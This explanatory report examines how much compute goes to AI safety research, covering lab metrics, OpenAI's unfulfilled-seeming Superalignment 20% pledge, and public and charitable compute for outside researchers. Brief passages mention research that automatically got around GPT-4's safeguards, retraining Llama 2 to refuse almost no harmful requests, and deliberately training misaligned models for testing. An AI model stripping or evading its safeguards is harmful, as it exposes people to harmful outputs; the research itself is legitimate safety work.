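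In the most damaging reply, a commenter said that frontier labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, though labs vary. Finke had expected them to publish successful results after perhaps six months. A lab with 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects might publish eight of each. Half of its publications would then concern safety, although only a tenth of its projects do. If the next year it published two capabilities projects and still eight safety projects, the safety share of its publications would rise to 80% with no change in its research. OpenAI's upward trend could therefore come from more safety research or from greater secrecy, and a count of publications doesn't show which.

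Publication counts also don't show how many chips the work used. One safety paper may report a few thousand conversations with an existing model, while a single post about a new model may follow months of training. Finke suggested using preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review, and giving more weight to papers with more authors. Preprints would bring in labs that don't keep a tidy index, and author counts would improve the estimate of human effort. But neither change would capture unpublished capabilities work or measure compute. Publication counts are more useful for measuring how much safety research a lab shares with people outside it.

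### Counting safety staff

Staff counts avoid part of the secrecy problem, because people who work on unpublished projects can still appear on team pages and professional profiles. But researchers in different fields use very different amounts of compute, so a field's share of staff can differ from its share of compute. If a hypothetical lab had 1,000 researchers, 150 of them working on safety, and safety got 6% of its research compute, as at Anthropic, then estimating safety's compute share from its 15% share of staff would overstate it by a factor of 2.5. The average safety researcher at this lab would have a little over a third as much compute as the average researcher in other fields.

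That gap would be more informative than either percentage alone, but it could have two explanations. Safety researchers might need fewer chips, as Anthropic suggests, or they might want more than they can get. A record of the requests that managers turned down would help to distinguish the two. Labs do think about compute per person. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the company's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", a claim that would be easier to interpret if Meta published a separate figure for safety researchers.

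Staff counts also depend on which jobs are labelled as safety work. Two people using the same profiles could get quite different totals if they disagree about whether to include policy staff, people who enforce usage rules, and engineers who split their time between safety and other work.

A newer problem with headcount figures is that AI agents now do some of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. If a safety team of 20 people directs hundreds of agents, its headcount is a poor measure of how much research it does. The number of agents it can run depends on how much compute it gets.

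## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to one part of safety research. Less than a year later it disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received close to 20%. It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the promise. On one natural reading, the company could probably keep it today with less than 1% of its compute.

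### The pledge of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They were starting a team, called Superalignment, to find out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. They thought one could arrive within the decade. In the opening paragraph they wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down they repeated the 20% and added a period, writing that OpenAI would use this compute for work on superintelligence alignment "over the next four years".

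The plan needed a lot of compute. Developers were aligning models largely by having people judge their outputs, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, a model roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on "vast amounts of compute". It would use more compute the more research it did. The team would train it using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and check it by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models, which have aims their developers don't want, to see whether its methods caught them. That would use compute on models that nobody intended to release.

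Leike tweeted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

### The resignations and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. In December the Superalignment team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Sutskever's departure from the company became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week.

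Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that they included a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and a safety culture that had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On compute, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is the best evidence of a shortage from a named source, and it comes from the person who ran the team. However, Leike gave no amounts, and "sometimes" is much milder than what other people said anonymously.

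OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make much stronger ones safe. The passages Kahn quoted from their reply don't mention compute.

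### What unnamed sources told *Fortune*

Kahn's article, published on May 21, 2024, is the main source for the claim that OpenAI didn't deliver. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never got an allocation of 20% and received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra GPUs for new projects, called "flex" compute, but the sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

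One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. If so, a lack of compute limited at least some of its projects. But this is one person's judgement, and Kahn doesn't describe the ideas or say how much compute they would have needed.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and the sources described Sutskever as the only member with enough influence to win compute for the team. Another said that the team had been short from the start. If the problem began after the attempt to remove Altman, it could be mostly due to Sutskever's loss of influence. If it began earlier, OpenAI was failing to supply the compute even when the promise was new and Sutskever, its chief scientist, was co-leading the team. Both accounts could be partly right if the shortage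 started early and then got worse.

The central claim is credible. All of Kahn's sources agreed on it, and Leike's signed statement is consistent with it. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because some feared losing their jobs and others their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. (Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms.) Still, people close to a team that lost an argument over chips aren't neutral, and nobody has published the budgets or the refused requests. Kahn also didn't report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If it refused most of those too, the refusals would look more like a general shortage than a decision to neglect safety.

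According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so 1% to 2% would be 1,000 to 2,000, or 40 to 80 for each of the 25 people left at the end. If the percentage counts chips, and the old ones did a third as much arithmetic as the rest, the team had only about 0.3% to 0.7% of the processing power. The *New Yorker*'s figure fits what Kahn's sources said, though some of the same people may have spoken to both.

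### What the wording allowed

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so compute it acquired later did not increase the amount promised. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post, for instance, reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total.

"Secured" is also vague. It could mean only chips that were already running, or it could include chips that OpenAI had contracts to use later. OpenAI's chief financial officer has since used the word in the broader sense, writing that securing compute takes "commitments made years in advance" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Including contracts could have made the base for the 20% several times larger.

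OpenAI promised the compute "over the next four years", which set a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table shows what these readings would mean at a lab that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year. The last row shows the popular reading, in which the 20% is calculated from the lab's total as it grows.

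| Reading of the pledge | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) |
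| A fifth of whatever the lab has | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) |

If OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, that amount fell as a share of its total, because its capacity roughly tripled each year. Friar gives the capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was 6.7% of the total in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Processing power grew faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more with each watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of the 2023 compute was about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which was 5.2% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2024 and 1.1% at the end of 2025. These figures use the capacity at the end of 2023, because OpenAI's announcement didn't state the amount for July. Even if the compute OpenAI called "secured" had included everything it was running by the end of 2024,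 a fifth of that would have been 6.3% of its capacity a year later.

20,000 H100-equivalents would still be 800 per person for a team of 25, and renting all 20,000 at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million a year. So Leike was right that it wasn't a small amount, and a team that had actually received it in 2023 might have struggled to use it all.

The promise is easier to keep if OpenAI could supply the compute at any time during the four years. Twenty thousand H100-equivalents running for four years would provide about 700 million GPU-hours, which the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could supply in about 17 days. OpenAI could therefore have given the team 1% or 2% at first, disbanded it, and still keep the literal promise by July 2027 through other teams. But that would fall well short of what the announcement led people to expect. Sutskever and Leike had hoped to solve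 the problem within four years, and compute that arrives in the fourth year can't help with experiments that researchers wanted to run in the first.

OpenAI published no starting amount, no schedule and no list of the work that would count, and it gave no outsider access to its records. Outsiders therefore couldn't have told whether OpenAI was saving the compute for later or had dropped the plan. According to Kahn, even the team itself had no clear measure to hold the company to.

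### How OpenAI has described the promise since

On July 22, 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), described the promise as 20% of the company's "computing resources", without limiting it to those secured by 2023. Altman posted on X on August 1 that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The company's formal reply to the senators did include the limit, referring to the resources it "had secured". OpenAI added that the commitment had always covered the whole company and that it still upheld it, but did not say what percentage of its compute currently went to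 safety.

OpenAI has a point about the team. In its 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also said many teams would contribute. However, it introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence of the opening paragraph, so it is easy to see why people thought most of the compute would go to that team.

The change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety efforts" is harder to defend. Sutskever and Leike wrote that the new work would come on top of OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe and to prevent misuse. Under the 2024 wording, those efforts could count towards the 20%. So could safeguard classifiers, which a company with hundreds of millions of users needs anyway. Taken literally, Altman's sentence would also commit OpenAI to much more compute than the original did, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant this.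 A fifth of everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times as many as a fifth of the 2023 amount.

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, revived wider complaints about the company in June 2025 with a long report, "The OpenAI Files". According to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report drew on hundreds of sources. The groups were campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and they aimed to collect concerns that were already documented. Repeating Kahn's account of the 20% would not strengthen the support for it. That would take new evidence, something like a budget or a record of requests.

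Such evidence had a chance to come out under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Altman defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a fifth of the 2023 compute cost $350 million a year, it would be 0.7% of that spending.

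Widely reported testimony doesn't seem to have covered how much compute the team received. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned the company's mission and structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise on compute.

### OpenAI's safety work after the team

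OpenAI spread Superalignment's work across its other research teams. By the end of May 2024, it had also set up a safety group led by board members, including Altman, which critics saw as the company policing itself. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, according to former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. This is one former employee's count, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI also had fewer people to use whatever compute it set aside for this work.

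Little is public about how the company now divides safety work between teams, and it doesn't seem to have promised any of them a fixed share of compute since. When the *New Yorker* asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." But a press officer's confusion is weak evidence about the company's research. *An Alien Mind*, an essay published in September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discusses the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded that summer also uses a good deal of compute. The company still works on the problem that Superalignment was set up to solve, but outsiders can't tell whether that work gets more compute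 than the team did.

### How far the case applies to other labs

The pressures that Kahn's sources described probably exist at every large lab. A four-year promise spans sixteen quarterly budgets, and in each one managers can find a more urgent use for the chips. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that more of it would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue faster, so managers could see what the company gave up with each chip that went to Superalignment. Other labs that sell their models face the same trade-off. The case is therefore fair evidence that a voluntary promise with no schedule and no outside check is easy to neglect. Later proposals for reserved shares are meant to fix those faults.

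The episode is much weaker evidence about how much compute safety teams get at other labs. The OpenAI team's most powerful member had tried to remove the chief executive, a situation few safety teams face. OpenAI is also open to this criticism only because it named a percentage, and a lab that promised nothing could have given its safety researchers less without facing the same criticism. Even the reported 1% to 2% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6% of research compute, because the OpenAI figure covers only one team and is probably a share of all compute. If half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2023, the Superalignment team alone had 2% to 4% of research compute, and the company's other safety teams would have added to that.

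## How much compute researchers outside the labs can get

In 2024 a typical university AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and most researchers had no money to rent more. Public programmes can give a project the equivalent of five or ten chips running nonstop for a few months, and occasionally more than a hundred for a year. Few of these programmes reserve any compute for safety research, and researchers can still wait weeks or months after approval before their experiments run.

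### What universities have

The four-GPU figure comes from a survey that Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported in *$100K or 100 Days*. Over three weeks in April 2024, they recruited academic AI researchers through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels. Fifty people from 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. They described the compute that one person or project could use for experiments, which is a better guide to whether an experiment is feasible than the size of a department's cluster.

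Most respondents could run four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more compute could run four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Many of these chips were A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, and some were desktop graphics cards that cost $1,300 each. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

The survey also found that 85% had no budget for cloud compute. This makes some financial sense, because a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. But a group that owns its chips and has no cloud budget can't rent another 50 chips for a month when a project needs them.

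Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits were much longer before conference deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, which limits how large a model they can work with. One respondent reported trouble with models above 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model).

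Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long training would take on such hardware, by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. Training Pythia-1B, a small open model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s with default settings and 18 days with the best mix of efficiency methods. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days even with those methods. Only 17% of respondents trained language or vision models from scratch, all with under a billion parameters, while 70–80% ran existing models, adapted them with further training or trained small ones.

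Fifty volunteers are weak evidence about universities in general. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the 85% figure, and people annoyed with their cluster may have been more likely to answer. The survey also covered AI researchers of all kinds, so safety researchers could be better or worse off.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026. Some universities have sizeable clusters. The University at Albany has 192 A100s, according to its *AI Supercomputer Access Request*. Stanford's AI institute has shared 40 H100s among its affiliated researchers since autumn 2024, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. A Swiss respondent to the survey expected 10,000 H100s for all of Switzerland's universities. These figures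 are totals for whole institutions or countries. If 50 people used Stanford's 40 H100s at once, each would have less than one on average.

### The US national programme

American researchers who need more compute can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched its pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives out time on publicly funded supercomputers, along with chips, credits and software from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it connected about 900 research teams and educators with these resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners.

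NAIRR is moving from a pilot to a more permanent programme, though it still has no permanent basis in law. In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, and can't be used for research or new chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

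*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) lists the federally supported machines available in January 2026. They included about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and 870 A100s, which together equal about 1,600 H100s, plus some older and more specialised chips. NAIRR users don't get all of that capacity, since some of the machines also serve other NSF programmes. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, put the capacity at about 5,000 H100-equivalents. But it counted 29,000 GPUs, compared with roughly 3,500 in the 2026 list, so it was probably describing an earlier set of machines.

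Researchers can apply for any project with an AI component if everyone on it works through an eligible US organisation. Citizenship rarely matters, but applicants need an institutional email address, which shuts out most independent researchers. Recipients must use the resources within 12 months and make their results public. At least two reviewers assess each full request, which is three pages long. The decision comes within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Researchers who want to try a machine first can request a smaller start-up allocation of up to three months, and reviewers assess these requests within two weeks.

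The amounts can be large by university standards. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives applicants a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours on A100s and 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, to cover 200 training runs. The researchers based this estimate on one run, which they had measured at about 500 GPU-hours. A second sample request, for $16,000 of credits to use an OpenAI model, multiplies the expected monthly use by the price per input and output token.

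They also show how a request fails. One applicant asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and cited earlier experiments that had taken 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, without explaining how those led to the larger figure. Reviewers also reject teams that can't show experience at a similar scale, which puts researchers who have only had four GPUs at a disadvantage. The start-up allocations should help, because applicants can use them to run a test and cite the result.

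Applicants seem to have a reasonable chance of getting compute. By about March 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. Some of the other requests were probably still pending, so the eventual success rate may have been higher. Applicants are not typical of American researchers, though. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing resources and three quarters of the computing time. NSF's main programme for sharing those resources, ACCESS, depends on an award that ends in 2027.

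NAIRR reserves no share of its compute for safety, and its emphasis on safety has weakened. The NAIRR Pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including interpretability and ways to assure that models obey safety guarantees. According to *NAIRR Program*, a page by ALCF, one of the government computing centres involved, the next call opened in May 2024 and listed AI safety as one of many focus areas, alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. By 2026 the list no longer included the word "safety", though its first focus area still covered work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Researchers could still argue that most technical safety projects fit that area, but those projects would compete with all other applications.

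### The UK's supercomputers

Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives out time on two supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which counts as about one H100. Zenith in Cambridge, which uses AMD chips, joined the scheme in October 2026, replacing an older machine. The government plans to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

The easiest way to get time on the AIRR supercomputers is the Gateway route, run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, and UKRI expects access to begin about a month after the application. Academics, companies and other British organisations can apply. A staff member sorts the applications into three tiers. If those in the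 top tiers request more hours than the machines can supply, UKRI chooses partly by lot, favouring people who haven't used the AIRR before. A project that has used 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. Small and medium-sized firms can apply through a separate route for up to 20,000 GPU-hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

Ten thousand GPU-hours over three months is enough to run between four and five GPUs around the clock. The typical academic in the 2024 survey had about the same number, though these GPUs are faster and run continuously.

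Larger projects had to apply through a separate call, the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed on July 17, 2026. It offered a total of 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in awards of between 50,000 and 1.4 million, enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Academic projects had to be led by someone of at least lecturer rank, and the earliest start was late August, over five weeks after the deadline. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals or lose their own. The government can also pause a project's access to free the machine for more urgent work.

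The call's priority areas included fusion energy, materials science and medical research, but not safety. A safety project might have qualified under one area, "AI for scientific discovery", if the applicant described it as work on new algorithms. The Gateway route suits safety research better, because its examples include algorithms that resist attack and explain their decisions. But UKRI also scores applications on how they support the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, and it doesn't set any hours aside for safety.

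### Britain's money for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has run a fund solely for alignment research. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government announced at the launch that Amazon's cloud business had also promised up to £5 million in computing credits. If 60 projects split the full £5 million evenly, each would get about £83,000 in credits. Grant money could also pay for compute.

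Many more people wanted to do safety research than the UK AI Security Institute's fund could support. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. This doesn't show that good safety projects lack compute, because the applicants wanted salaries as much as chips, and many of the funded projects were in fields like economics and learning theory that may need few chips.

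Winners also had to wait. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute told applicants to expect a decision between November 5 and 19. The government announced the first grants on February 20, 2026. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, so a team that rents chips may have to pay for them before the grant money arrives.

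A second round was due that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applications are now closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Safety researchers in Britain have therefore lost access to their most generous public source of compute, and the sources still open to them support safety as one topic among many.

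### California, Europe and Canada

California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, would be the scheme most closely tied to safety legislation. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, provided for a group of experts to design it and report by January 1, 2027. The cluster's stated purpose is to support AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, but the law doesn't set aside a share for safety research. The cluster can't be built until the legislature funds it, so researchers can't yet apply for GPU-hours.

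The European Union shares its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its "AI factories" offer free compute and technical help to start-ups and small firms, and scientists can apply through separate calls. In December 2024, Canada announced a compute strategy of up to C$2 billion, including C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. Canadian academics mostly rely on national clusters that allocate time through competitions. Neither the EU nor Canada seems to reserve a share for safety research, though Canada's AI safety institute helps fund the Alignment Project.

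### Charitable clusters and shared models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends chips for free to researchers who work on the safety of machine learning. The whole cluster is for safety research, so these researchers don't have to compete with fusion and medicine projects for compute, as they do elsewhere. The cluster is small, with 80 A100s, though an earlier version of CAIS's *Compute Cluster* gave the number as 256.

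According to the earlier page, new outside applications were open only to people who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. A student can't apply alone, because CAIS's *Getting Started* tells users to have the senior researcher on their project contact an administrator. CAIS doesn't publish a typical waiting time or a limit per project.

Still, researchers have used the cluster for some well-known work, including an automated method for getting around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. In another project, researchers spent a few hundred dollars to retrain Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

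The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by NSF, reduces the number of chips researchers need by letting them share one running copy of a large open model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a researcher who wants to study its internal calculations needs at least two A100s just to load it, and a hundred researchers working separately would need 200. With the service, researchers write an experiment on a laptop and send it in to be run on the shared model, then get back the internal values they asked for. This suits interpretability well but helps much less with projects that have to train a large model, since the users would then need different copies.

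People early in their careers can also get compute through fellowships. Anthropic's safety fellows each get roughly $60,000 of compute over four months, on top of a stipend, according to the grants website Granted. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 30,000 GPU-hours, enough to run ten H100s for the full four months. That is more than twice as many as a UK Gateway project can use at once. Other funders sometimes cover chips or model access in a research grant if the applicant budgets for it.

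### Company credits and the dependence they create

AI companies also give researchers credits to use their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credits per project, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program focuses on safety and alignment work. Both companies also offer academics free or discounted subscriptions, and NAIRR passes on credits from each. The credits usually pay for a model's answers, so they suit a researcher who wants to test how a model responds to 10,000 prompts. But a researcher who wants to examine its internal workings, or retrain it in a new way, needs the model's weights.

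The kind of compute support researchers receive seems to be associated with which AI models they use and whether they build on them. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited AI models. They used language models to read each paper's funding acknowledgements and classify whether its authors had only mentioned a model, used it or built on it. Papers whose authors had received company cloud or model credits were less likely to centre on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Papers supported by donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use open models and to build on them.

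Having credits for one company's model may lead researchers to use that model, but researchers who already plan to study GPT-4 also have a good reason to ask OpenAI for credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan therefore treat their results as associations. Their sample covers all of science, and 44% of the papers had no funding section, so the size of the effect among safety researchers could be quite different.

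This dependence creates another problem for safety research. Outsiders are most useful when they can publish findings a company won't like, and someone whose next experiment needs that company's credits may hesitate to do so. A company can also end its support for reasons unrelated to the research. Amazon, Google and Nvidia were all on NAIRR's list of cloud providers, but by September 2025 all three were "on pause", and they still were in January 2026. A project that had planned to use one of them would have had to wait or move its software and data elsewhere.

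Companies can also give generous support. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged a million H100-hours to NAIRR, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), enough to keep 114 H100s running for a year. Even the Alignment Project gets £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI. Outside researchers would be more independent if they refused all such support, but they would have considerably less compute.

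### Why an award may not turn into access

A researcher who wins credits or a subscription may still need their university's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026) calls this problem the "authorization gap" in *After the Award*. Universities have rules on buying software, protecting data and involving students, and all of these can apply to an AI company's offer even if it is free.

Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 access programmes on September 19, 2026 and studied the ten that met her criteria, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The terms were coded in two separate readings, each with the help of an AI model. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. Six didn't state how long the access would last, and seven published nothing on whether recipients had used it. For eight or nine, depending on the reading, the terms didn't make clear that a winner could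 start the intended work without further action by their university.

That last result is the least certain. The two readings often gave different answers on it, and the count includes cases where the terms were unclear, as NAIRR's were judged to be in both readings. Lavinda had also expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, but found only three across the ten programmes. So the documents support only the modest conclusion that the programmes rarely explain what happens after an award.

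Her second piece of evidence is her own case. She had won a 25-seat workspace for a research team at a US university. Under the university's policy, staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked permission for supervised students to use the workspace with public data only, and received a ticket. Eighteen days later nobody had approved the request, refused it or asked for more documents, and the university still hadn't replied when she published.

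One unanswered ticket isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, and 18 days is shorter than NAIRR's ordinary review. The case is still worrying because the company could count 25 seats as delivered even though the team did no research with them. NSF's 800 projects and the Alignment Project's 60 are also counts of awards, not of use. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that get used and how long recipients take to start using them. This would take little effort and would show whether outsiders lack compute or lack permission.

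Permission is probably less of a problem on a university's own cluster, where staff have already settled the rules. Supercomputers bring other delays, because researchers have to install their software on an unfamiliar machine, move their data and then queue. An award that expires after three months leaves little time to try again if the first attempt fails.

### How this compares with a large lab

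The CAIS cluster is a good test case because it is used only for safety research. Its 80 A100s are equivalent to about 25 H100s, since an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 70,000 times as many.

Peak speed slightly understates the older chips' performance. In Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements, four H100s trained Pythia-1B in 8 days and four A100s took 18, which would make the cluster worth about 36 H100s. By that measure, OpenAI still has almost 50,000 times as much compute.

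But OpenAI uses most of those chips to serve customers and build new models, so a lab's safety compute is a better comparison. Anthropic's 6% came to roughly 71,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 2,800 times the size of the CAIS cluster. The low estimate is 30,000, or about 1,200 times its size. Anthropic's safety researchers would use the 8 million GPU-hours in Britain's large-project call in about five days, or eleven on the low estimate.

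OpenAI's Superalignment team was well supplied compared with researchers outside the labs, even though its leader complained of struggling for compute. Based on the *New Yorker*'s figure, each team member may have had about as much compute as CAIS now has for all its users.

The table shows how much compute one outside project or person can get, converted into H100-equivalents running nonstop for the length of the award, assuming an H100-hour costs $2.

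| Source of compute | Amount | Period | H100-equivalents running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in 2024, with A100s | 4 chips | Days at a time | 1.3 |
| NAIRR model request, A100 part only | 50,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | 1.8 |
| UK Gateway route, on Isambard-AI | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4.6 |
| UK route for smaller firms | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 9 |
| Anthropic safety fellow | $60,000 | 4 months | 10 |
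| UK large-project call, smallest award | 50,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | 5.7 |
| UK large-project call, largest award | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 12 months | 160 |

A ratio of 70,000 to one overstates the disadvantage for a project that needs few chips. Khandelwal and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU-hours on their whole benchmark. On eight of the CAIS cluster's 80 A100s, a job of that size would take about ten days. A researcher with a million chips would save those ten days at most, and would still have to design the experiment and interpret the results. The project that removed Llama 2's refusals cost a few hundred dollars, so it wouldn't have needed a lab's resources either. How many safety projects need this little compute depends on what they involve, especially whether they have to train a large model.

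For a project that needs 1,000 H100s at once, the ratio is a better guide. The CAIS cluster can't run such a project, even slowly, if the model doesn't fit on it. The largest British award wouldn't allow it either, unless Isambard-AI's managers let the project use its hours in short bursts. More chips wouldn't help outside researchers study the internals of the strongest closed models, because the labs don't release the weights.

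## How to estimate what a safety project costs in compute

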